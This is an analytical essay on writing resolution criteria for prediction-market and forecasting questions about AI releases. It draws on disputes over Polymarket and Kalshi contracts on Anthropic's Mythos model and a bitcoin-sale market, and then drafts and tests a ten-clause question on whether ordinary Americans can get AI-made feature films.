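Kalshi's contracts name a source agency, the organisation whose information should determine the outcome. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, a partner's copy of a Kalshi contract, names OpenAI, although Anthropic makes Mythos. The record in ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026) also links to OpenAI's website. Kalshi's staff could presumably settle the contract correctly despite this error, but the same contract bans employees of the source agency from trading. Read literally, that clause would ban OpenAI's employees but not Anthropic's, who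 would be covered only by a separate ban on trading with inside information.

| Site | Who proposes the answer | How users can object | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Someone who posts a bond | Post another bond in time | UMA token holders |
| Kalshi | Exchange staff | Complain to the exchange | Exchange staff |
| Metaculus | Administrators | Write to the administrators | Administrators |
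| Manifold | The market's creator | Appeal to moderators | The creator, except in rare cases |

Kalshi's standard terms let it review an outcome before it pays out, at its own discretion.

On Metaculus, resolving a question as Annulled would fit if the benchmark's owner withdrew the test before anyone could use it, while Ambiguous would fit better if the public version of the model was on sale but nobody could establish whether it passed the test. Manifold can cancel a market and return the stakes.

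### The Mythos market

Polymarket opened its market on the release of Claude Mythos at 12:32 pm Eastern time on 27 March 2026, the day after a data leak revealed the model. Anthropic hadn't announced the model and might rename it, so the market would resolve Yes if Anthropic released either a model named "Claude Mythos" (the criteria gave "Claude Mythos 5" as an example) or the leaked model under another name.

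Traders already knew in April that the public version might have another name. Manifold's *Will "Mythos-class" model be called Mythos?* gave a 59% chance that it would be called Mythos. Polymarket still had not changed its wording on 30 May, according to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?* (2026).

The two models that Anthropic launched on 9 June each met only one of the two criteria, because Mythos 5 wasn't public and Fable 5 had the wrong name. Soon after the launch, Polymarket replaced the sentence that defined a qualifying model.

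| Route to a Yes | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Claude Mythos", with or without a number | Any official name that includes "Mythos" |
| Same model as in the leak | Anthropic or "a consensus of credible reporting" must confirm it | Someone must confirm it, but the sentence specifying who is gone |
| Anthropic's description | Not a route | Anthropic "officially describes" the model as "Mythos-class" "or similar" |

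The access requirements stayed the same. Fable 5 now qualified through the third route.

According to Fanpage.it, traders objected that Fable was much more limited than the leaked model. They could also argue from the old text that an updated model is not the same model. The leaked model was already in testing in March, and *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as updates to Mythos Preview, the version that partners received in April. It also seems odd to conclude that Anthropic had released Mythos if it kept something called Mythos 5 from the public.

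The old text also supported a reasonable case for Yes. It listed "Claude Mythos 5" as an example of a qualifying name, and Fable 5 had the same weights as Mythos 5. The headline of Fortune's (2026) report on the launch referred to Anthropic's first public Mythos model, which is some evidence of the "credible reporting" that the criteria allowed. The term "Mythos-class" was also in use long before the dispute, so Polymarket hadn't invented it to get a particular result.

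The market for 9 June settled Yes through UMA, and Orrery showed it as resolved by 13 June. Each contract asked about release *by* a date, so the contracts for later dates became Yes too, and people who had bet on No lost. A separate market asked about the exact release date, and people who had picked the wrong day lost there. After the launch, Yes shares for 10 June in that market traded for a fraction of a cent, according to Struct (2026).

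Kalshi reached the opposite result. Its contract required "a model called Mythos" to be released to the public, outside a closed beta. Octagon AI (2026) reports that the chance of a release before 1 August fell 82 percentage points to 7% on 9 June. Hari's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026) confirms that Kalshi's contracts for 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September all settled No.

The change in wording may have affected the result less than the anger suggests. According to MEXC, shortly before the launch Polymarket's traders gave an 81% chance of release by 10 June, while Kalshi's gave 43% even though the deadline there was three weeks later, on 1 July. Traders attributed the drop on Kalshi to rumours of the name Fable. Polymarket's traders apparently expected Fable to count there, though some may have been betting on how Polymarket would intervene rather than on what its text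 meant.

Polymarket could have kept the old wording and let UMA's voters decide whether Fable was the leaked model. It could then have opened a new market with better wording, which it did anyway the next morning. Polymarket's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by…?* (2026) used the "Mythos-class" definition from the start. Kalshi also listed a separate contract that covered both names. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, that contract paid Yes and the older one stayed open, without any rule changes.

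### The day it happens or the day someone confirms it

A week before the Mythos dispute, Polymarket's traders had argued over a date in a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May, but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June.

The original criteria required a sale by the deadline and listed on-chain data, disclosures and credible reporting as sources, according to CryptoPotato's *Trader Claims Polymarket Scammed Him for $500K on MicroStrategy’s Bitcoin Sale Market*. They didn't specify when the evidence had to appear. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Traders challenged two proposed outcomes, as the crypto writer Frances describes. By then, the price of No was about 99.9 cents,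 so hardly anyone expected the voters to disagree with the note. The final review resolved the market to No on 3 June. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* covers the vote and the lawsuit that followed.

A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint gives the best argument for Polymarket's decision. Polymarket had refused late information before, and if new facts could always change an answer, some bets might never be final. That is a reason to set a cut-off for evidence, but it doesn't explain why the cut-off should be the same minute as the deadline for the sale rather than, say, a month later.

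Some of the losing bets had little to do with forecasting. Trading stayed open during the dispute, so one student, Hunter Guo, could buy Yes contracts after Strategy had disclosed the sale. He already knew what Strategy had done and was betting on how Polymarket would interpret its own rules. He lost $35,000. In all, 1,838 accounts had bet $3.8 million on Yes before the note made those bets worthless.

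The same problem can easily arise with AI. A company might open a model to everyone at 11 pm on the last day of a question, and reporters might not test it until the morning. Or a researcher might show in August that a model already on sale in June could do the task. The question's author should set one deadline for access and another for evidence, perhaps 30 days later. Researchers would then have time to check, and forecasters would know when the answer becomes final.

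### Changing the rules after people have bet

The platforms argue that they can't foresee every event, and that a clarification helps everyone interpret the rules the same way. Polymarket's spokeswoman told the Journal that clarifications keep outcomes consistent with a contract's "stated terms and intended meaning". Staying silent can also be unfair, because if staff have already decided how they will read an ambiguous sentence, traders who don't know the decision may keep losing money to those who guess it correctly.

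Critics reply that a clarification can amount to a new rule. Todd Snyder, a former New York gaming commissioner, compared a market whose terms traders can't rely on to "a rigged casino". Two traders in the Strategy market, William Wood and Thomas Bush, have sued Polymarket in New York. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, they argue that Polymarket controls outcomes despite the UMA vote, because it writes the rules, posts the clarifications and accepts the result. No court has ruled on these claims.

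Kalshi's clarifications have also caused trouble. It had a market on who would "officially lead" Venezuela on 1 June, after US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January. Most traders favoured the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez. Maduro's price rose sharply and Rodríguez's fell sharply after Kalshi announced on 15 April that, if the contracts expired that day, the market would resolve to Maduro. He was in jail in New York, but Venezuelan institutions still recognised him as constitutional president.

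A user had pointed out the ambiguity to Kalshi's staff in March, a day after telling other traders about a "serious mispricing opportunity". Kalshi said that users can't profit from their own reports because they can't predict what a clarification will say. This seems too strong, because a trader can expect to profit without knowing what it will say. Someone who buys a contract at 10 cents and thinks there is a 30% chance that a clarification will make it pay $1 expects to triple their money.

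Clarifications also damage forecasts on sites where nobody bets money, because some people answered the old wording and others the new. The site can reduce the damage by publishing the old and new text with the date, saving the forecast from just before the change and asking people to update. Clarifying early helps most. The 9 June note on what would happen if Mythos got another name determined who got paid, but in April it would have been a routine correction.

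A reasonable rule would let platforms clarify which reading of the existing words applies, but not add a condition or a new way to qualify. Under that rule, a note that Fable was "the same model" would have been a legitimate, if debatable, interpretation. The "Mythos-class" route broke the rule by adding a new way to qualify. The cut-off for evidence in the Strategy market also broke it, by adding a condition, unless traders should have known about Polymarket's earlier decisions. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission has proposed rules that list "settlement ambiguity" as a possible reason to prohibit a contract, so platforms may soon have a stronger incentive to write clear criteria from the start.

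### How long access must last

None of the Mythos contracts specified how long the public had to keep access. That mattered when Anthropic withdrew Fable three days after its release. A minimum duration would have changed the date, as the table shows. The table counts 1 July, when access returned, as a full day.

| Minimum uninterrupted access | Qualifying access begins | Earliest day the resolver can confirm it |
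|---|---|---|
| One hour | 9 June | 9 June |
| Seven days | 1 July | 7 July |
| 30 days | 1 July | 30 July |

With a deadline of 30 June, the question resolves Yes under a one-hour rule and No under a 30-day rule. With a deadline of 15 July, the answer under the 30-day rule depends on whether the 30 days must begin or end by then. Requiring only that they begin by the deadline is usually better. Otherwise, a question about 2026 would exclude every release after 2 December, even if the model stayed on sale for years.

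The minimum period of availability should depend on the question's purpose. For questions about economic use, 30 days is sensible, because a firm won't reorganise its work around a tool that may disappear within days. For questions about misuse, an hour may be long enough, because someone could get dangerous instructions in that time and withdrawing the model later wouldn't take them back.

Outages need an exception, because few online services run for a month without interruption. One option is to require access on at least 27 of 30 consecutive days. The 30-day period should start on a day when people have access. Otherwise, Fable's public availability could be dated to 28 June, when the model was still switched off, because people had access on 27 of the 30 days from 28 June to 27 July.

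A **gradual return** of access makes the start date less certain. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it would "begin restoring access tomorrow" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). If restoring everyone's access had taken a week, the 30 days should have started when the percentage of eligible users with access reached the threshold that the question uses for a new release.

**Recalls** after the minimum period shouldn't undo a Yes when a question asks whether the public *gets* a capability by a deadline, because the public did get it. An author who wants to know whether people still have the capability on a particular day has to ask that instead. On 20 June, the two questions would have had different answers for Fable, because the public had already got it but nobody could use it.

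**Retired models** should matter only if the capability goes with them. Companies often replace a model within months, and the successor can usually do the same tasks. The 30 days should therefore continue as long as some public model passes the test, even if its name changes. A clause for economic use might read:

> The public must have access to the capability on at least 27 of 30 consecutive days. The 30 days must start on a day with access, no later than the deadline, and that first day is the date of availability. Different models may provide the capability on different days. A later outage, recall or retirement does not change the answer.

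### What counts as proof

A developer's announcement is fairly good evidence that a model is on sale, because customers would quickly notice if it weren't. It is much weaker evidence of what the model can do, since the company chooses the examples and may have tested a different version. Official information from Anthropic was the main source for Polymarket's Mythos contract. That was adequate for establishing that a model had been released, but would have been poor evidence that the public version could find serious software flaws.

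The independence of a news report depends on its sources. Fortune's launch report drew on an interview with Anthropic's head of product management, who explained why the company was confident in its safeguards. Ten outlets that repeat the same interview provide about as much evidence as one. For questions about access, a report by a journalist who opened an ordinary account is stronger evidence than all ten.

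Using public leaderboards is cheaper than running a new test. Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* (2026) requires a public model to match Mythos Preview's scores on at least three of five coding benchmarks. The threshold on SWE-bench Pro, for example, is 77.8%. The scores have to come from official leaderboard submissions, so a model could be on sale and meet every threshold but not count if its company published the scores only on its own website.

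Questions based on a leaderboard also need a set time for reading the score. A Polymarket contract on Mythos's first score on a coding leaderboard, copied by Struct, used noon Eastern time on the day after the model first appeared. That is precise, but the score may rest on few votes by then. For a question about capability, a month's average would be better.

The strongest evidence is a demonstration that somebody else can repeat. The tester publishes the tasks, the model version, the settings, the cost and the full record of each attempt, and a stranger with an ordinary account gets a similar result. If the tasks are too sensitive to publish, the tester can show them to a few independent reviewers.

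### Asking a council

Some criteria will always need judgment, such as whether a legal opinion is good enough to use. An author can give these decisions to a resolution council, a small group that agrees in advance to settle the question. After the deadline, its members read the evidence, hear objections and vote, then publish their reasons. If the answer is a number that nobody can measure exactly, each member can give an estimate and the council can use the median.

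Five members who each spend six hours at $150 an hour would cost $4,500. If a council handled 30 related questions and each member spent two hours on each question, it would cost $1,500 per question. A research funder could afford this, but most people who write questions on Manifold could not.

A council makes fewer errors than one judge if its members make different mistakes. If each member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But members who come from the same profession or read the same vague wording may all make the same error. Forecasters may also start to predict the council's opinions instead of what AI can do.

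A long-running question also needs a rule for choosing replacement members. If each of the five has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, there is only about an 8% chance that all five will remain after ten years.

UMA's token holders resemble a very large council, but nobody selects them for their knowledge of the subject. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports critics' claims that a small bloc of anonymous holders effectively controls the votes and has a financial stake in the results. A council can at least ban its members from betting on the question and require them to disclose any ties to the developers.

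### When nobody runs the test

Even a good council can only weigh the evidence that exists. A capability may be on sale to the public for months without anyone proving that the model has it, because the test is expensive or because the people who have noticed it would rather make money from it.

The forecast then depends on both whether the capability is available and whether somebody demonstrates it. If there is an 80% chance that it will be available, and a 60% chance that somebody will demonstrate it if so, the chance of a Yes is 48%. A reader who takes 48% as the chance that the public will have the capability underestimates that chance by 32 percentage points.

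The best solution is to commission the test when the question opens, with a named tester and enough money set aside. A prize for the first valid demonstration is cheaper if nobody succeeds, but people may not enter if they expect someone else to get there first. Either way, the author has to decide what happens if no test takes place. Defaulting to No would be simple, but it would treat missing evidence as evidence that the capability was missing. It would be fairer to annul the question:

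The named tester runs the test on public versions in the 14 days before the deadline. Anyone else may submit a repeatable demonstration made before the deadline. Evidence may appear up to 30 days after the deadline. If a valid test fails and no valid demonstration succeeds, the question resolves No. If nobody completes a valid test or demonstration, the question is annulled.

An annulled question gives forecasters no score, so the author shouldn't rely on this rule to save money on testing. The 30 days for evidence also won't help if the tester starts too late. A company can change or withdraw a model overnight, and after 12 June nobody could have gone back to find out what the public could do with Fable 5 that week.

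## A full definition, written out and tested

One of the most popular AI questions on Manifold explicitly doesn't require the public to have access to the AI, though someone must confirm that it exists. The question, *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie*, is by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The AI has to work from a prompt, such as "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The result should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film, though it only has to be "pretty good".

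This is an existence question, so a private system never used outside one company could resolve it Yes. In its 2026 forecast under the same title, which sets the deadline at 1 January 2028, FutureSearch notes that a closed demonstration by a major laboratory would be enough. By June 2026, 4,463 people had traded on Alexander's question and put the probability at 32%, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. To turn it into an access question, an author has to add most of the clauses and fix the ones that traders found unclear.

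### What traders disagreed about

Traders on Manifold disagreed about "pretty good". One thought small glitches in the background shouldn't matter if viewers could follow the plot, while another thought the result had to seem like a real film. They also asked how long a prompt could be. Most who replied thought pasting in a finished script wouldn't count, but the text doesn't rule it out.

Another trader asked whether it would count if Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scripted a film and edited it together from separate clips. The best reply proposed that one person should be able to make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or 1,000 films with 20,000 seconds. This standard allows any amount of preparation beforehand but no human work on the individual film beyond the prompting.

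Films made with AI in 2026 show why that matters. *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film shown at Cannes in May, has AI-generated characters, settings and props. But its makers generated 16,181 clips to get the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes, or about 64 clips per shot. Their prompts averaged 3,000 words (Hindustan Times, *This Cannes Film Cost $500,000 to Make. $400,000 Was AI Compute Costs*). In December, *Gods Don't Give Gifts* became the first film with only AI-generated images to get a major cinema release. About 31 people worked on it, and its director told CBS News that the team had spent a year working 60-hour weeks (*First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*).

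*Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* (2026) describes an attempt that came closer to Alexander's idea. The author had twelve models from five companies adapt a novel into a 108-minute film, with Claude Fable 5 coordinating the others. It still took a lot of human help. The author typically wrote about 400 lines of corrections after watching a cut. The author considers the finished film a failure.

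Other questions on Manifold supply useful numbers. *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?* requires a film of at least 90 minutes, limits the prompt to 2,048 characters and settles disputes about quality with a survey of 100 random people. It defines the "general public" as a potential audience of more than 4,625,000 people in a region larger than 140,000 square kilometres. But this definition covers only the film's audience, so a film could meet it even if nobody outside the studio could use the AI.

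Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able to accurately follow*, which is also about films, does require the AI to be "publicly accessible and reasonably affordable". The author first defined affordable as less than roughly $100 per film, later offered to change that to $50, and promised to spend up to $5,000 on testing.

### The new resolution criteria

The draft below uses 31 March 2028 as the deadline, since few people would call April "early 2028". The title includes the price and the country because Metaculus advises against titles that mislead readers about how a question might resolve. The purpose comes next so that the resolver can fall back on it. *Systematizing Epistemics* calls any guidance about a question's motive an asset, especially when experts have to judge the outcome.

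> **By 31 March 2028, will an ordinary adult in the United States be able to get a good full-length film from one prompt for $100 or less?**
>
> The purpose is to find out whether ordinary Americans have gained lasting access to AI that turns a short idea into a film as good as a studio's, without needing filmmaking skills, special connections or a lot of money.
>
> 1. *Task.* Five people each request a film with a prompt of up to 2,048 characters. The film must last at least 90 minutes, and AI must produce the script, pictures and sound. Nobody may edit the film or select scenes. If the product offers a choice of scripts, the user picks one at random.
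> 2. *Pass mark.* Twenty randomly chosen US adults watch each film without being told who or what made it. A film passes if at least 11 of them consider it about as good as a typical Hollywood film with a budget above $100 million. At least three of the five films must pass. Refusals and unfinished films count as failures.
> 3. *Users.* The five are adults who use a computer daily but have never written a program or worked on a film. Each spends no more than two hours on the task and has the film within seven days. They may use published instructions and any AI tools on public sale.
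> 4. *Access.* Any US adult can get access by signing up and paying the listed price. Nobody selects among applicants. At least 90% of adults could pass any identity or age check, and at least 90% of eligible applicants have access within seven days.
> 5. *Price.* The five users together spend no more than $100 for each film that passes, including tax and failed attempts. Nobody has to pay more than $200 to start. Discounts with an end date don't count.
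> 6. *Computer.* The AI may run remotely, or on one new computer that costs no more than $3,000 and is in stock in the US. The computer's cost doesn't count towards the $100.
> 7. *Country.* At least 90% of US adults live where providers lawfully offer the AI. Access through VPNs, leaked weights or copies that breach a licence doesn't count.
> 8. *Duration.* The public has access on at least 27 of 30 consecutive days, starting on a day with access no later than the deadline.
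> 9. *Evidence.* A tester named when the question opens runs the test in the 14 days before the deadline, then publishes the prompts, films, receipts and votes within 30 days after the deadline. Anyone else may submit a test that follows the same rules by the same dates. If a valid test fails and none succeeds, the question resolves No. If nobody completes a valid test, the question is annulled.
> 10. *Unforeseen cases.* Five people, named when the question opens and barred from betting on it, settle unclear cases by majority vote. They choose the reading that best fits the purpose, and may not add conditions or overrule a clear rule.

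The viewers are the main expense. At $25 an hour for a two-hour film, 100 viewings cost $5,000, the amount promised for the 2030 question. A panel of 100 people for each film would cost $25,000. Panels of 20 are unreliable for a single film but work fairly well for five. If 60% of Americans would approve of each film, any one film passes 76% of the time, and at least three of the five pass 90% of the time. If only 40% would approve, at least three pass 2% of the time.

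The price clause could easily determine the outcome. The maker of the 108-minute film calculated that, at Google's price of $0.10 per second of video, the footage in the final cut would cost $645, or $5,146 with the rejected clips included. If the $5,146 total fell by a factor of 10 a year from July 2026, as the cost of some text benchmarks has, it would reach $100 in about 1.7 years, in April 2028, which is almost exactly the deadline.

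But nobody has shown that video prices fall that quickly, and the $5,146 film wasn't good enough to pass. Wasting fewer clips may reduce the cost more than lower prices would. If the first version of every clip were usable, the film would cost $645 at first and $100 after about 10 months if prices fell at the same rate.

### Five invented cases

To test the draft, it helps to write down the answer that fits the purpose for each case before applying the clauses.

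| Invented case | Answer that fits the purpose | Draft's answer | Clause responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service makes superb films for $40 each but sells only to film studios | No | No | Access |
| A free model makes passing films but needs a $6,000 computer | No | No | Computer |
| A free program lets a coding agent combine five companies' models, at $45 per film | Yes | Yes | Task and users |
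| A $20 service is open to everyone but closes after 12 days | No | No | Duration |
| A $30 service makes excellent original films but refuses to use characters under copyright | Yes | Depends on the prompts | Pass mark |

The case of the $6,000 computer is harder to decide than it looks, because someone who made 200 films with it would pay only $30 for each, plus electricity. The answer is still No because few people want 200 films, and someone who wants one would have to spend $6,000 first. The question could resolve Yes later if another company ran the model on its own machines, as the model's licence may allow, and sold films for $20.

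The copyright case exposes a flaw in the draft, which lets the five users ask for anything and counts refusals as failures. If each user has a 40% chance of requesting characters from an existing franchise, there is a 32% chance that at least three of them will. The service would then fail even if every film it made was excellent. One trader on the 2030 question thought a copyright filter might well block the *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* crossover.

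The author can repair the pass mark by adding two sentences:

> Before the test, the tester replaces any prompt that asks for living people, or for characters, stories or settings still under copyright. Prompts may use works in the public domain.

With this change, the service gets a Yes if its films are good enough. The change allows for only one kind of refusal, so a service that refuses to make a war film would still fail that prompt. The main drawback is that the change excludes Alexander's own example. Anyone who cares about crossovers could ask a second question that requires one.

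### What extra clauses do to a forecast

Suppose an AI that can make such films exists, and the clauses on users, access, price, country and duration each have a 90% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

If the clauses are always either all met or all failed, the chance that all are met is 90%. If no two clauses can fail at once, it could be as low as 50%. If we take the 32% on Alexander's question as the chance that the capability exists, the forecast for the access question would be 19% if the clauses are independent and 29% if they are all met or all failed together. This is only an illustration, because the new pass mark differs from his.

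The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because how the developer releases the AI affects several clauses at once. A company that wants a mass-market product will open sign-ups, set a price that households can afford, make the product easy to use and try to keep it running. A company worried about lawsuits or computing costs may sell only to studios, at studio prices, with tools for professionals.

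Suppose there is a 90% chance that some company launches a mass-market product. If one does, each clause has a 98% chance of holding. If none does, each has an 18% chance. Each clause still has a 90% chance overall (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18), but the chance that all five hold is 81%, compared with 59% if the clauses were independent. Forecasters can first estimate the chance of a mass-market launch, then how likely each clause is to hold if it happens.

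OpenAI's withdrawal from video is a real example. In March 2026, it decided to close its Sora video app, according to a Wall Street Journal report that a trader quoted on Manifold. The same decision ended the version of Sora for developers and ruled out video in ChatGPT, so people who planned to use any of the three lost access. Bloomberg's *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reports that the shutdown also caused a partner's cartoon, intended to showcase OpenAI's video technology, to miss its planned Cannes debut.

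An open-weight model might be free for everyone to download but need an expensive computer to run, so it would meet the clause on access but fail the one on cost. The same product, or combination of products, has to meet all the clauses. The question therefore wouldn't resolve Yes if a $20 service made bad films and a $2,000 service made excellent ones.

Some clauses are also much less certain than 90%. Revid (2026) already advertises complete short films from a single written prompt, for people with no editing experience. That is the company's claim, but it suggests the clause on users may be fairly easy to meet and that length, quality and price are the difficult parts. Suppose the price clause has a 50% chance of holding and the other four have a 90% chance each. The chance that all five hold then ranges from 33%, if they are independent, to 50%, if they overlap as much as possible.

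### One strict question or several

A No on the strict question wouldn't show whether the films were bad or were excellent but cost $150 each. An author can find out by asking several questions that share a task and differ in one clause. Each variant below is easier to meet than the original.

| Clause that changes | New wording | What a Yes here and a No on the original would show |
|---|---|---|
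| Price | $1,000 per passing film | The AI works but is too expensive for most people |
| Access | Services sold only to studios also count, and the testers may borrow an account | Developers are holding the AI back |
| Duration | One day of access is enough | The public had the AI and lost it |
| Pass mark | Viewers compare the films with *The Room*, a famously bad film | The films are watchable but not good |

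Anything that meets the original also meets these variants, so if any variant has a lower forecast than the original, somebody has made a mistake. The gaps between the forecasts also show how much people expect each clause to matter.

Manifold already has a pair of questions that works this way. *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* copies Alexander's question but uses *The Room* as the standard. It stood at 68% in September 2024, and a trader remarked around then that it was at almost twice the main market's price. Traders therefore seem to have thought that the lower standard added roughly 30 percentage points to the probability. Part of the gap could also be because the two questions appear to have different judges.

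The forecasting firm Good Judgment calls groups of related questions "question clusters", according to Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*. An author choosing between variants can ask which answers would change people's minds most. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues did this for AI risk in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three very accurate generalist forecasters, collected 75 questions, and measured how informative each would be about whether AI will cause human extinction.

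The extra questions may not need extra tests, because viewers can compare the same films against both standards, and receipts show whether a film cost less than $100 or $1,000. Finding enough forecasters is harder. The 2030 question about film prompts attracted 16 traders, and a set of five questions might divide a similar number between them. A busy site can support a whole set, but the original and the $1,000 variant are probably enough for a site with few forecasters, because price is the access clause most likely to fail.

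### A short question and a trusted judge

The criteria above run to several hundred words, while Alexander's text has fewer than 60. Few people will read ten clauses before they bet, and those who do might predict how 20 strangers will vote, though they wanted to know about the future of cinema. Luckbox calls this conflict the "rigor-relevance trade-off". Its example is a business that cares about market conditions but can only get a rigorous forecast of something narrower, such as the average US tariff on Chinese imports on a particular day.

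Numbers can also make a question look more precise than it is. Manifold's *In which year will an AI-generated movie become the first major box office success?* requires AI to create at least 99% of the "script, dialogue, and core creative content". A judge could count the lines of a script but would have no way to measure 99% of a film's narrative choices, so the resolution would still depend on the judge's opinion.

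A trusted judge can recognise a result that fits a question's wording but not its intent, and can deal with events that nobody foresaw. But forecasters also have to predict how the judge will decide. One trader on Manifold worried that Alexander might accept a film in which the characters' legs blended together. Another replied that Alexander would never do that, and a third thought he might resolve No even if AI films existed, because he didn't like their quality. Other users have opened separate markets on how he will decide. He may still judge well, but some of the 32% is a forecast of his decision.

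A short access question could keep the judge and only the most important numbers:

> By 31 March 2028, will an ordinary American be able to type a short prompt and get a good 90-minute film, using something anyone can buy, for $100 or less? The named judge decides.

A sensible judge would give the right answer in three of the five invented cases. The service for studios fails, the program for coding agents passes, and the service with a copyright filter passes without a repair. The other two are unclear, because anyone can in theory buy a $6,000 computer, and 12 days is long enough to make a film. Adding "on a computer that costs no more than $3,000" and "for at least a month" would settle both, and the question would still be shorter than Alexander's.

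For a question on Manifold with a well-known judge, this version is probably better than the ten clauses. It costs nothing to run, people can understand it quickly, and the judge can ask for a proper test if the answer isn't obvious. The ten clauses make more sense when people bet real money, when the judge might leave before the deadline, or when a funder needs to know exactly what a Yes means. On Polymarket, anonymous token holders make the final decision, so nobody can promise traders a sensible judge.
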